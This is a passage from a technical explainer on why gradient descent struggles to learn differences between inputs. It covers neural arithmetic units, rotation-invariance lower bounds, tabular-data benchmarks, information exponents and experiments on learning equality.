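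One faster remedy is to reduce the step size late in training. After 9,200 steps at η = 0.001, the difference has nearly reached its full size. If η then drops to 0.0001, the leak falls to about 0.10 within roughly 115 steps, because the sum direction is steep enough to adjust quickly even with small steps. The whole run takes about 9,300 steps instead of 92,000. *The Step Decay Schedule* (2019) shows that repeatedly cutting the step size by a constant factor is near optimal for least squares.

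The other remedy is to keep the step size constant and average the weights. At η = 0.001, a random deviation in the sum lasts about five steps, so averaging over the last 1,000 steps removes most of it and leaves a leak of about 0.03. The averaging should start late because including early weights would make the difference too small. *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2013) proves that for least squares, a constant step size with averaging makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, even if some directions are arbitrarily flat. Since step size decay is standard practice, this noise is probably a modest obstacle in most training runs.

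### Rounding can erase the difference

Computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a = 10.02 and b = 10, both are rounded to 10 and their difference becomes 0. No choice of weights can recover the original difference, and a built-in subtraction helps only if it happens before the rounding.

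For inputs in this range, rounding gives a − b an error with a standard deviation of about 0.026. This is negligible if d has a standard deviation of 1, but if d had a standard deviation of 0.05, the error would be about half as large as the signal.

Two weights stored in bfloat16 can be exact negatives of each other, because the format stores the sign separately. But just below 1, bfloat16 values are 0.0039 apart, so rounding erases any update smaller than about half that gap. Engineers therefore commonly keep a more precise copy of the weights and apply the updates to it.

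### Experiments on exact subtraction

Research on neural arithmetic has tested directly whether networks learn to subtract. Trask, Hill and colleagues began one line of this research, on specialized arithmetic layers, with *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018). They wanted networks to handle numbers outside their training range. They first trained small nonlinear networks to output the number they received, using numbers from −5 to 5. The networks could represent this function at least approximately, but their errors rose steeply outside that range.

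Their proposed remedy was the neural accumulator (NAC), a linear layer without a bias in which each weight is

tanh(ŵ) × sigmoid(m̂),

where training adjusts ŵ and m̂. The product always lies between −1 and 1 and tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1, so the layer prefers to add, ignore or subtract its inputs. The neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU) combines a NAC with a second part for multiplication and division, and a trained gate that chooses between them.

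In the main test, a and b were sums over different parts of a list of numbers, and the network had to output a − b. The score was 0 for a perfect network and 100 for an untrained one. The NAC and a plain linear model both scored 0.0 inside and outside the training range. A network with ReLU6 (a ReLU with a maximum of 6) scored 0.0 inside the range and 29.0 outside. By this measure, a linear layer learns subtraction well, and the errors come from the nonlinear function.

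A score relative to an untrained network can hide small errors, because an untrained network's error is so large. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) uses a pass/fail threshold instead. The network gets 100 numbers, between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in testing. The quantities a and b are each the sum of 25 of these numbers, with some numbers in both. A run passes if its average squared error in testing is below that of a nearly perfect network whose first-layer weights are each off by 0.00001. Each run lasts up to 5 million steps, with batches of 128 examples and no label noise.

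Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, then introduced the neural addition unit (NAU). It drops the tanh and sigmoid and trains the weights directly, limiting them to between −1 and 1 after every step. A penalty, which is zero when a weight is exactly −1, 0 or 1, grows from step 5,000 to step 50,000, so that each weight can first get close to the right value. These are the pass rates over 100 random starts, with two layers of each kind:

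| Layers | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear | 100% | 7% |
| ReLU | 62% | 0% |
| NALU | 14% | 14% |
| NAC | 100% | 100% |
| NAU | 100% | 100% |

The pass mark is much stricter for subtraction than for addition, so the first row is weaker evidence than it looks that plain linear layers struggle with subtraction. In the nearly perfect network that Madsen and Johansen give as an example, every weight that should be 1 is slightly too low and every weight that should be 0 is slightly too high. These errors mostly cancel when the second layer subtracts b from a, leaving an error of 0.00002 × (a − b), typically about 0.0001, but they accumulate to about 0.004 when it adds a and b. A network's typical error therefore has to be more than 30 times smaller to pass on subtraction than on addition.

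Slow directions are unlikely to explain the gap between 100% on addition and 7% on subtraction. In both tasks the network must work out which of 100 similar inputs belong to a and b, and the loss is equally flat along the directions that distinguish them. The linear networks passed on addition after 63,000 steps on average. Together with Trask and colleagues' score of 0.0, this suggests that most linear networks learned to subtract but didn't reach the required precision.

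Since the task has no label noise, plain SGD could in principle have kept getting more precise. Madsen and Johansen used Adam with its default settings, and Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. A decaying step size might have let more of the linear networks pass.

The NAC and the NAU passed the same strict test every time, so their constraints clearly helped. But the constraints can't have worked simply by forcing every weight to a whole number, because in the NAC's successful subtraction runs the worst weight was on average 0.23 away from −1, 0 or 1. With two layers, errors in one can make up for errors in the other.

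### Small errors grow outside the training range

An error in a weight changes the output in proportion to the input. In the earlier example, if the weights fail to cancel by 0.001, the output is off by 0.01 when c is 10 and by 1, as much as the signal itself, when c is 1,000. The mismatch adds to the training loss only through the output errors it causes at the sizes of c that occur in training.

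A narrow training range can also leave the size of the difference nearly undetermined. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, tested this with a single layer and two inputs drawn independently from one of nine ranges, with 25 random starts for each range. Two numbers between 1.1 and 1.2 are always nearly equal, even when drawn independently. The layer has no bias to absorb their mean, so the mean acts as a common component, and the condition number is (variance + 2 × mean²) / variance.

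| Training range | Condition number | Steps for the NAU to learn subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 55 | 6,100 |
| 1 to 2 | 55 | 6,000 |
| 10 to 20 | 55 | 5,900 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | about 3,200 | 16,000 |

The NAU always succeeded, and the time it took tracked the condition number regardless of input size. The iNALU, an improved NALU that restarts when training stalls, succeeded in every run on the first four ranges but in only 56% of runs on the last.

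On addition, the NAU needed only about 5,000 steps even for inputs between 1.1 and 1.2, probably because neither of its weights can exceed 1. Training quickly brings their sum to 2, which is possible only if both are 1. For subtraction the weights must sum to 0, which 0.3 and −0.3 satisfy as well as 1 and −1, so the unit still has to learn the size of the difference between them, as the linear calculation predicts.

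The condition number doesn't fully explain the failures. The NAC's success rate on subtraction was 0% for inputs from 0.1 to 0.2, 20% for 1 to 2 and 84% for 10 to 20, although all three ranges have the same condition number. Even the NAU began to fail on inputs from 1.1 to 1.2 when Mistry and colleagues added 98 irrelevant inputs.

### Newer ways to get exact answers

*The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the two weights at 1 and −1. Training only has to set a gate between ordinary arithmetic, where these weights subtract, and arithmetic on logarithms, where they divide. The unit passed on subtraction from every random start and in all nine ranges, but this doesn't show that training can find the weights, because the designer supplied them.

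When Curry trained the weights along with the gate, training succeeded much less often. The loss now had many saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. For subtraction, part of the loss surface also pushed the weight on the second input toward a wrong value. Opposite signs do seem hard to learn here, unlike in a single linear layer, because training the gate at the same time makes the loss non-convex.

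Other recent work gets exact results by calculating with digits. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) trains small networks on the intermediate steps of arithmetic, and they made no errors on the long examples tested. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts the rules that such networks have learned and proves them correct for numbers of any length. A network that chooses among a few symbols can tolerate small errors in its weights, because a slightly wrong weight usually leads to the same choice. In a dense layer that subtracts real numbers, every such error reaches the output. *Sketchpad* (2026) surveys earlier neural arithmetic, including the specialized units, and notes that none of it is exact by construction.

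## How many examples does it take to find the right inputs?

When Mistry and colleagues added 98 irrelevant inputs to their subtraction test, even the unit that had always succeeded began to fail. A dense layer in a real network often has this problem on a larger scale, because it receives hundreds or thousands of inputs and must learn which two to subtract. With fewer examples than inputs, gradient descent can fit every example exactly and still get the weights almost entirely wrong. Longer training doesn't reduce this estimation error, because it comes from having too few examples.

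### One hundred examples, one thousand inputs

Suppose a linear layer has d inputs, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct answer is x₁ − x₂. Independent inputs have no common component, so slow directions and imperfect cancellation do not arise here. The correct weight vector w* has a 1, a −1 and d − 2 zeros, so its squared length is 2. That is also the average squared error of a layer that always outputs 0.

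Training starts with all weights at zero and uses k examples, with k smaller than d. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so the weight vector always stays in the k-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. Gradient descent converges to the only weight vector in that space that fits all the examples. This vector is the projection of w* onto the space, because the part of w* perpendicular to every training input doesn't affect the training labels.

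The average length of this projection follows from symmetry. Independent normal inputs have no preferred direction, so every target of length 1 has the same average squared projection. For d targets at right angles to each other, the squared projections onto a k-dimensional space always add up to k, so each averages k/d. Gradient descent thus recovers on average a fraction k/d of the target's squared length. The expected error on a new example is the squared length of the missing part:

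test error = 2(1 − k/d).

With d = 1,000 inputs and k = 100 training examples, the test error is 1.8 out of 2.0, although the training error is zero. The condition number of the training data is only about 4, so gradient descent fits the labels to within 1% in about 15 steps. But reducing the test error to 1% of its starting value takes 990 examples.

On average, the trained layer gives x₁ a weight of 0.1 and x₂ a weight of −0.1. The other 998 weights are random, with a typical size of 0.013. About 1.62 of the 1.8 test error comes from the two relevant weights being ten times too small, and the other 0.18 comes from the irrelevant weights.

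The examples contain enough information to do much better. The two relevant weights are about seven times the typical size of the others, so an engineer could keep the two inputs with the largest weights, refit with only those and get the exact answer. In principle even one example is enough, because its label will match only one of the 999,000 possible differences between two inputs, but gradient descent doesn't search through them.

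The result is worse if x₁ and x₂ are similar. When their correlation is 0.99 and the other inputs are still independent, the average weights on x₁ and x₂ are about 0.001 and −0.001. Gradient descent fits the labels almost entirely with the 998 irrelevant inputs, and the test error is about 11% higher than that of a layer that always outputs 0.

### Why a deeper network does no better

Adding layers doesn't help if the first layer is an ordinary dense layer trained by gradient descent, because the network is then a rotation-invariant learner. Rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change such a learner's predictions. If the learner starts from random weights, the rotation must leave the probabilities of its possible predictions unchanged.

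Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove this one training step at a time:

1. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. Rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves every such sum unchanged.
2. If the random start has no preferred direction, as with independent normal weights of equal variance, the rotated starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones.
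3. The gradient for a first-layer neuron is the input vector times a number that depends on the inputs only through the weighted sums. A gradient step on rotated data is therefore the rotated version of the original step.

So the first-layer weights for the rotated data remain a rotated copy of the weights for the original data throughout training. The later layers receive only the sums, so they can have any structure. Weight decay doesn't break the invariance, since rotation preserves the squared length of the weights.

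When the inputs are independent and normal, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. A rotation can turn x₁ − x₂ into a combination of all 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.045 or −0.045. A rotation-invariant learner therefore has the same expected test error on x₁ − x₂ as on the combination of all 1,000 inputs.

If the target points in a completely random direction, no learner can have an average error on new examples below 2(1 − k/d), because the training labels don't depend on the part of the target at right angles to the training inputs. A rotation-invariant learner does equally well on every target of the same length, so this lower bound also applies to it when the target is always x₁ − x₂. A single linear layer that starts from zero reaches the bound, and no deeper network with a dense, symmetrically initialized first layer can do better.

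Even adding x₁ − x₂ as a 1,001st input only reduces the linear layer's error from 1.8 to about 1.25, because training still has to pick that input out from the other 1,000.

### The Hadamard theorem

The main theorem of Warmuth and colleagues uses inputs that are all 1 or −1. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of such numbers in which any two rows are at right angles, meaning that they agree in exactly half of their positions. Each row serves as one example, and each column as one input. For d = 4:

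| Example | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The correct answer is simply one of the inputs, other than the constant x₁. The learner trains on k randomly chosen rows, and its error is the average over all d rows, including those in the training set. For any network with a dense first layer, a symmetric random start and gradient descent, the expected squared error is at least

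1 − k/(d − 1).

With d = 1,024 and half of the rows in the training set, the bound is just under 0.5. So even if the network is perfect on the training rows, its average error on the other half is at least 0.999, compared with 1 for always answering 0.

The proof rotates the rows of the table onto the coordinate axes, which is possible because they are at right angles and equally long. The first row then has the value √d in one position and zeros elsewhere, the second has √d in a different position, and so on. No two rows have a nonzero value in the same position, so the training labels give no information about the other labels, except that half of all labels must be 1 and half −1. The best guess for every remaining row is therefore the average of the remaining labels, which is close to 0. A rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions on the original table, even though one of its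 columns contains the labels.

The theorem is about a single input, so it doesn't directly cover x₁ − x₂, but the bound for normal inputs does because it holds for any fixed combination of inputs.

### One chain per input

Warmuth and colleagues contrast this with a linear network they call spindly, in which each input has its own separate chain of two links to the output. If the links for input i have weights uᵢ and vᵢ, the total weight on that input is uᵢvᵢ. The network can represent exactly the same functions as a single linear layer, but when it is trained by gradient descent, its expected error is of order (log d)/k. For d = 1,000 and k = 100, this is about 0.07, ignoring the constant factor, compared with at least 0.9 for a dense first layer.

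The chains favour solutions with few inputs because large weights grow faster than small ones. Let g be the slope of the loss for the total weight uv. A small gradient step then changes uv by

−η(u² + v²)g.

A dense layer would change the weight by −ηg. The chain's step size also contains the factor u² + v², which increases as the weight grows.

In the earlier example of x₁ − x₂ with 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ start at about 1 in size. The other 998 are random, with a typical size of 0.14, because in only 100 examples every input correlates slightly with the labels by chance. In a dense layer's first step, a typical irrelevant weight moves only about a seventh as far as a relevant one, but together the irrelevant weights account for about 90% of the step's squared length.

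Now let every chain start with u = 0.045 and v = 0. For small steps, each total weight follows

uv = 0.001 × sinh(2S),

where S is the sum of all the steps that a dense layer would have taken with the same slopes. The function sinh grows exponentially, so the relevant weights reach a size of 1 when S is about 3.8. By then S is only about 0.54 for a typical irrelevant input, which gives a weight of 0.0013. By this rough calculation, all the irrelevant weights together add less than 0.01 to the test error. The effect depends on a small start. If u started at 1, the factor u² + v² would be nearly the same for all chains at first, and the network would learn much as a dense layer does.

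The log d / k result holds under narrower conditions than the lower bound. It assumes inputs between 0 and 1, a single noise-free input as the target, one pass through the examples and predictions clipped to the allowed range. To compare the two results on similar inputs, Warmuth and colleagues prove a second lower bound, a quarter of the first, for inputs of 0 and 1. Their network also gives both links of a chain the same weight, so the total weight is u² and can't be negative. It therefore can't represent x₁ − x₂, which requires two separate weights per chain, as in the calculation above.

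### When there are more examples than inputs

If the labels are exact and there are at least as many examples as inputs, least squares finds the right weights. With ten inputs, ten examples are enough. Layers in language models typically have thousands of inputs but train on trillions of words, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely reason for them to fail to learn a weighted difference.

Label noise makes the handicap last longer. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, consider m copies of d examples at right angles to each other, with labels equal to one input plus noise of variance σ². For any rotation-invariant learner, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is at least

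(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m).

With d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and m = 10, the lower bound on the error is 0.09 after 10,000 examples. A learner that knew which input mattered could reach an error of 0.0001. For large enough m, the paper proves an error of order σ² log d / (md) for an update rule closely related to the chain network. This is smaller than the lower bound by a factor of roughly d / log d.

That advantage depends on stopping training at the right time. With more examples than inputs, all these methods eventually reach the same least-squares solution, which includes some fitted noise. The chain network's weights pass very close to the correct ones before they start to fit the noise. Gradient descent on a dense layer learns signal and noise at the same rate, so its weights never get as close.

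Warmuth and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on Fashion MNIST, which contains small images of clothing in ten categories. The network classified 85% of test images correctly with either a dense first layer or chains in its place, although the version with chains took longer to train. They then doubled the number of inputs by adding random noise pixels. The chain version stayed at 85%, while the dense version fell to 71% and gave the noise pixels almost as much weight as the real ones. This experiment is better evidence of what happens in practice than the theorems are, because real images don't have the symmetric distribution that the theorems assume.

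None of the lower bounds apply to Adam, because its per-weight step sizes break the invariance, but breaking the invariance isn't enough to favour solutions with few inputs. In their analysis of a linear layer with noisy labels, Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam and its older relative Adagrad move away from such solutions and learn the noise before the signal. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, shows why. In the example with 1,000 inputs, its first step moves all the weights by the same amount, so the two relevant weights account for 0.2% of the step's squared length, compared with about 9% for gradient descent. It is an open question whether Adam has the same tendency in networks with hidden layers.

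### From Ng's theorem to tabular data

The argument goes back to Ng (2004), *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, which defined rotational invariance for learning algorithms and listed neural networks trained by backpropagation (the standard way of computing gradients) as an example. Ng considered tasks in which the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold. He proved that for every rotation-invariant learner, some task of this kind requires a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs. The difficult task may differ between learners, whereas the Hadamard theorem gives one task that is difficult for all of them.

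Ng also showed that a different penalty on the weights can remove the problem. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, is rotation-invariant with the usual penalty on squared weights. With a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. In his experiment with 100 examples and one relevant input, error stayed low with the absolute-value penalty even at 1,000 inputs, but approached 50% with the squared penalty, no better than guessing.

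Decision trees are another of Ng's examples of learners that aren't rotation-invariant. A tree tests one input at a time, such as whether age is above 40, so it treats the original inputs differently from mixtures of them. This became relevant to the long-running question of why methods that combine many trees used to beat neural networks on tabular data (spreadsheets whose columns hold different kinds of quantities).

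In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) altered the data to look for the cause. Their benchmark had 45 datasets, with up to 10,000 training examples each in the main comparison, and trees were ahead however long the researchers searched for good settings. They then randomly rotated the inputs of the datasets with numerical columns. This didn't change the accuracy of ResNets, which here are dense networks with shortcut connections between layers, but the trees lost so much accuracy that the neural networks came out ahead. In separate experiments, adding uninformative columns widened the gap between ResNets and trees, and removing them narrowed it.

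The reversal shows that the original columns carry information that trees use and ResNets don't, but rotation invariance may not account for the whole gap. Grinsztajn and colleagues also found a separate weakness: neural networks had trouble with irregular target functions. A shortage of examples in the k/d sense can't explain the gap, because the benchmark included only datasets with at least ten times as many examples as columns. The 2024 result on noisy labels fits better, since it applies even when there are many more examples than inputs.

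### Trees and neural networks in 2026

Trees no longer have a general lead on tabular data. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran untuned models from three families on 1,815 datasets and counted how often each family produced the best model. The shares were 31.6% for boosted trees, 33.9% for neural networks trained on the dataset itself, and 34.5% for TabPFN, a Transformer trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. TabPFN reads a new table's training rows as context and predicts without further training.

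A plain dense network with two hidden layers was still not competitive in that comparison, but RealMLP, a dense network with carefully chosen settings and preprocessing, did much better. Neural networks have therefore caught up, but they needed more than plain dense layers to do so.

Newer pretrained models have moved ahead on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, were all either pretrained tabular models or highly optimized systems that combine several methods. *TabAbax*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives later standings of 99 methods, in which tuned neural networks and tuned boosted trees are close together, below the leading pretrained models.

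The ranking of models changes on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets, including some where the test rows come from new groups, such as a hospital that doesn't appear in the training data. Pretrained models were competitive or best on datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but conventional trees and neural networks did better on grouped and larger datasets. Prior Labs found that its newer model narrowed these gaps, but tuned combinations of dense networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. Its report of this remaining weakness is fairly credible because the company develops TabPFN and took part in *Beyond IID*.

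These benchmarks compare complete systems, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from giving up rotation invariance, but some evidence suggests that it contributes. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first version of that model, tested the effect of rotating the data. Boosted trees lost most of their accuracy, a dense network lost none, and TabPFN lost a little. So the first version depended only slightly on the original columns, and like the dense network, it got worse when uninformative columns were added. Before combining columns, TabPFN-3.5 passes each value through sine and cosine functions at several frequencies and also encodes the value's rank within its column. These steps make the model depend on the original columns, as the chains do in the spindly network.

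## What changes when the network needs a nonlinear function of the difference?

Many tasks need a nonlinear function of the difference rather than the difference itself, such as the distance |a − b| or whether a equals b. These functions are still easy to represent, but they need a hidden layer, which makes the loss non-convex. For symmetric functions such as |a − b|, the first gradients also contain almost no information about which inputs to subtract.

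### Two hidden units with opposite weights

The distance between two numbers is the sum of two rectified differences:

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

A network can compute |a − b| as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), using two hidden units with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For a = 5 and b = 3, the first term is 2 and the second is 0, and swapping a and b swaps these values. If a and b are whole numbers, ReLU(1 − |a − b|) is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise, so an equality test takes one more unit.

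The same two units show why the loss isn't convex. Swapping their weights gives a second solution with zero loss. Halfway between the two solutions, every first-layer weight is 0, so the network outputs 0 for every example and has a positive loss. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

Training can now get stuck permanently, even if the network receives the difference z = a − b as its only input. Suppose it computes ReLU(w₁z) + ReLU(w₂z), and w₁ and w₂ both start out positive. Whenever z is negative, both units output 0 and have zero gradient. Training ends with w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is right for positive z but wrong for all negative z, and half of the loss remains. Two random starting weights have the same sign half of the time, so half of all runs fail. With ten hidden units, all the signs agree in only one run out of 512, so extra width that the solution doesn't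 need can make training much more reliable.

### The information exponent

When a and b are two of many inputs, the network also has to find them. Suppose it receives d independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is g(z), where z = (a − b)/√2 is the difference rescaled to variance 1.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) works out how many examples SGD needs to find such a direction. The learner is a single unit that already uses the right function g and only has to find the weights. It sees each example once, and its weight vector always has length 1. Its progress can be measured by the overlap m, the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the correct ones. With d inputs, a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs.

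To see how fast m grows, write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of mutually uncorrelated functions of a normal variable:

h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, and so on.

The coefficient u_j is the average of g(z)h_j(z), and measures how much of h_j the function g contains. Apart from label noise, the expected squared error is then

2 × [u₁²(1 − m) + u₂²(1 − m²) + u₃²(1 − m³) + …].

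The information exponent k is the index of the first nonzero coefficient, counting from u₁. When m is small, the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1). With 10,000 inputs and a random start, that factor is 1 for k = 1, 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.0001 for k = 3.

Increasing functions of the difference have exponent 1, because a higher z goes with a higher g(z). For the sign of a − b, u₁ is about 0.80, so a linear layer trained on the signs would still find the right direction. Functions that are even, meaning they give the same value for z and −z, have u₁ = 0. Changing the sign of every input leaves |a − b| the same but turns a into −a, so a is uncorrelated with |a − b|, and so is b. The distance |a − b| and the squared difference both have exponent 2, as does a test of whether a and b are within some fixed distance of each other. Odd functions can have a higher exponent than 1. Both z and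 z³ have exponent 1, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3.

### From the exponent to the number of examples

A rough calculation turns the exponent into a number of examples. Each step raises the overlap by about (δ/d) × m^(k−1), where δ sets the step size. The overlap starts at 1/√d, so without noise it reaches a useful size after about

- d/δ steps if k = 1,
- (d log d)/δ steps if k = 2, because m then grows by a constant percentage per step,
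- d^(k/2)/δ steps if k is 3 or more.

A large δ would make this fast, but gradients from single examples are noisy. After T steps the noise has moved the overlap by about δ√T/d, which must not exceed the overlap's initial value, 1/√d. So δ can be at most about √(d/T). Setting δ to this limit gives T = d for k = 1, d(log d)² for k = 2, and d^(k−1) for k = 3 or more. Up to logarithmic factors, these match the numbers of steps that Ben Arous and colleagues prove sufficient. For k = 2 they also prove that SGD needs at least about d log d steps.

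| Target | Information exponent | Examples needed, roughly | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, sign of z, ReLU(z) | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| absolute value of z, z², test for near-equality | 2 | d log d | 6,900 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion |

The last column ignores constant factors, so only the ratios mean much. Losing the first-order signal adds a penalty of only about a factor of log d for the functions of a difference that people usually want. The penalty is much larger for functions that few tasks need.

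The shape of the training curve also changes. For k = 2 or higher, Ben Arous and colleagues show that almost all the examples are used searching for a useful overlap, after which learning is fast. In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, the search took most of 300,000 examples for z² and most of 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started the weights at an overlap of 0.5 instead, training converged quickly for both targets. An architecture that supplied even a rough version of the difference would skip this search.

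These numbers apply when the learner uses the same function as the target. Otherwise, each u_j² in the loss becomes u_j × v_j, where v_j is the learner's coefficient. A linear layer has only v₁, so |a − b| gives it no signal, however many examples it is trained on. A ReLU unit has positive v₁ and v₂, and moves toward the difference when the target is |a − b|. For a near-equality test, u₂ is negative, so only units with a negative output weight learn the difference, and the others are pushed away from it.

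The learner is also artificial because its weights always have length 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removes that restriction and proves that ordinary SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples, or d if k is 1 or 2, for a broad set of networks whose first layer is linear. When the overlap is small, the gradient noise is much larger than the signal, so the weights move almost like a random walk and reach the right direction only as a tiny bias accumulates.

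### Using the same examples twice

The figures in the table apply when SGD sees each example once. In 2024 several groups showed that repeating examples can lower them drastically. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 5,000 inputs on batches of 15,000 examples. For z³ − 3z, the network's weights clearly overlapped with the right direction after two gradient steps on the same batch, but the network learned nothing when trained on fresh batches.

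Repetition helps because the first step changes the network's output on the same examples it will see again. Take an example with input vector x and label y. A step of size η changes the weights in proportion to ηyx. This shifts the weighted sum on that example roughly in proportion to ηyd, since the squared length of x is about d. The next gradient depends on the shifted sum, so it contains terms in y², y³ and higher powers as well as y. For y = z³ − 3z, the label is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it (the average of y³z is 324). The second step can therefore use a first-order signal that the first step didn't have.

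*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in ordinary training over several epochs (passes through the data), where the network sees many other examples before one repeats. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) show in *From Information to Generative Exponent* that the step size must be large enough, because the useful extra terms are multiplied by powers of ηd. If the first step on each batch is too small, these terms are negligible and learning takes as long as it does when each example is used once.

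Reusing examples does not give |a − b| a first-order signal. If y is an even function of z, then every function of y is also even in z and therefore uncorrelated with z. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. For polynomials, it is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Consistent with this, Dandi and colleagues found that two-step learning failed for the even polynomial z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Reusing examples makes unusual targets easier to learn, but |a − b| stays at exponent 2.

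For even functions, using all the data at every step can remove the remaining factor of log d. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the target z² and a version of it capped at large values in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. In one of their settings, training amounts to finding the dominant direction of the average of y times the products of the inputs. Without the cap, the largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and the example with that label contributes about 2d(log n)/n to the average. Unless n is well above d log n, a few extreme examples outweigh the real signal, and training on all the data does no better than one-pass SGD. With the cap, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for training on all the data, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. They also prove that, with the capped function, squared loss and small initial weights, about log d steps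 on the full data recover the direction exactly.

On this theory, learning |a − b| from independent inputs should be only moderately harder than learning a − b. If a and b are similar, gradient descent also learns slowly along the direction of their difference, which adds to the difficulty.

### An early experiment on equality

Experiments on small networks seemed to show a much worse problem. In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) trained networks to decide whether two binary vectors of length n were equal. The plain network had 2n inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, and two outputs for "equal" and "unequal". The data contained every possible equal pair for short vectors, or 1,000 random equal pairs for long ones, and as many random unequal pairs. They trained each network with Adam for 20 epochs on three quarters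 of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the test accuracy over 10 runs.

They then added n units with fixed weights, each computing |xᵢ − yᵢ| for one position i. In one version they added these units to the inputs, and in the other they added them to the hidden layer.

| Vector length n | Plain network | Differences added to the inputs | Differences added to the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
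| 2 | 52% | 82% | 100% |
| 3 | 55% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 52% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

At n = 10 the plain network was no more useful on new pairs than guessing, which gives 50%, although 10 hidden units can represent the answer. The expression |(x₁ − y₁) + 2(x₂ − y₂)| is zero only if both bits match, so two hidden units can check two bits, and ten units can check all ten with no weight larger than 2.

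Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with up to 10,000 pairs. The plain network classified all its training pairs correctly but only 48% to 55% of the test pairs at every length. The better results for n = 30 and n = 100 disappeared. Widening the hidden layer from 10 to 100 units made no difference, and using five hidden layers instead of one raised accuracy at n = 3 from 55% to 61%. Even with 95% of the data used for training, accuracy at n = 10 reached only 68%. The network had memorized its examples, so this failure belongs under "wrong on new data" rather than "too slow".

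The result is striking, but it is weak evidence about equality in particular:

- At n = 2 there are four equal pairs and four unequal ones, which leaves two for testing, and at n = 3 there are four for testing. With two test pairs and ten runs the average should be a multiple of 5%, so the reported 52% can't come from the procedure exactly as described.
- Weyde and Kopparti didn't search systematically for good training settings. They tried up to three hidden layers and up to 30 units.
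- The plain network also did badly on tasks that need no hidden layer. For n = 3 it reached only 75% on deciding whether x is at least as large as y when both are read as binary numbers. That is a threshold on a weighted difference, 4(x₁ − y₁) + 2(x₂ − y₂) + (x₃ − y₃).

The middle column of the table raises the most doubt. Equality, like |a − b|, has no first-order signal, because each bit is 0 or 1 about equally often in equal and unequal pairs. But giving the network |xᵢ − yᵢ| as an input removes this obstacle, because the pair is equal exactly when the n extra inputs add up to zero, which a single unit can check. If the network still gets only 75% at n = 10, or 65% in the later study, the cause is probably the training setup or the small data sets, and the same problem may have held back the plain network. The experiment does show that fixed differences in the hidden layer work even under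 poor conditions.

### Inputs that are always zero

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a more principled reason for such failures in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He trained networks on even numbers in binary, whose last digit is always 0, and found that what they learned about equality didn't carry over to odd numbers.

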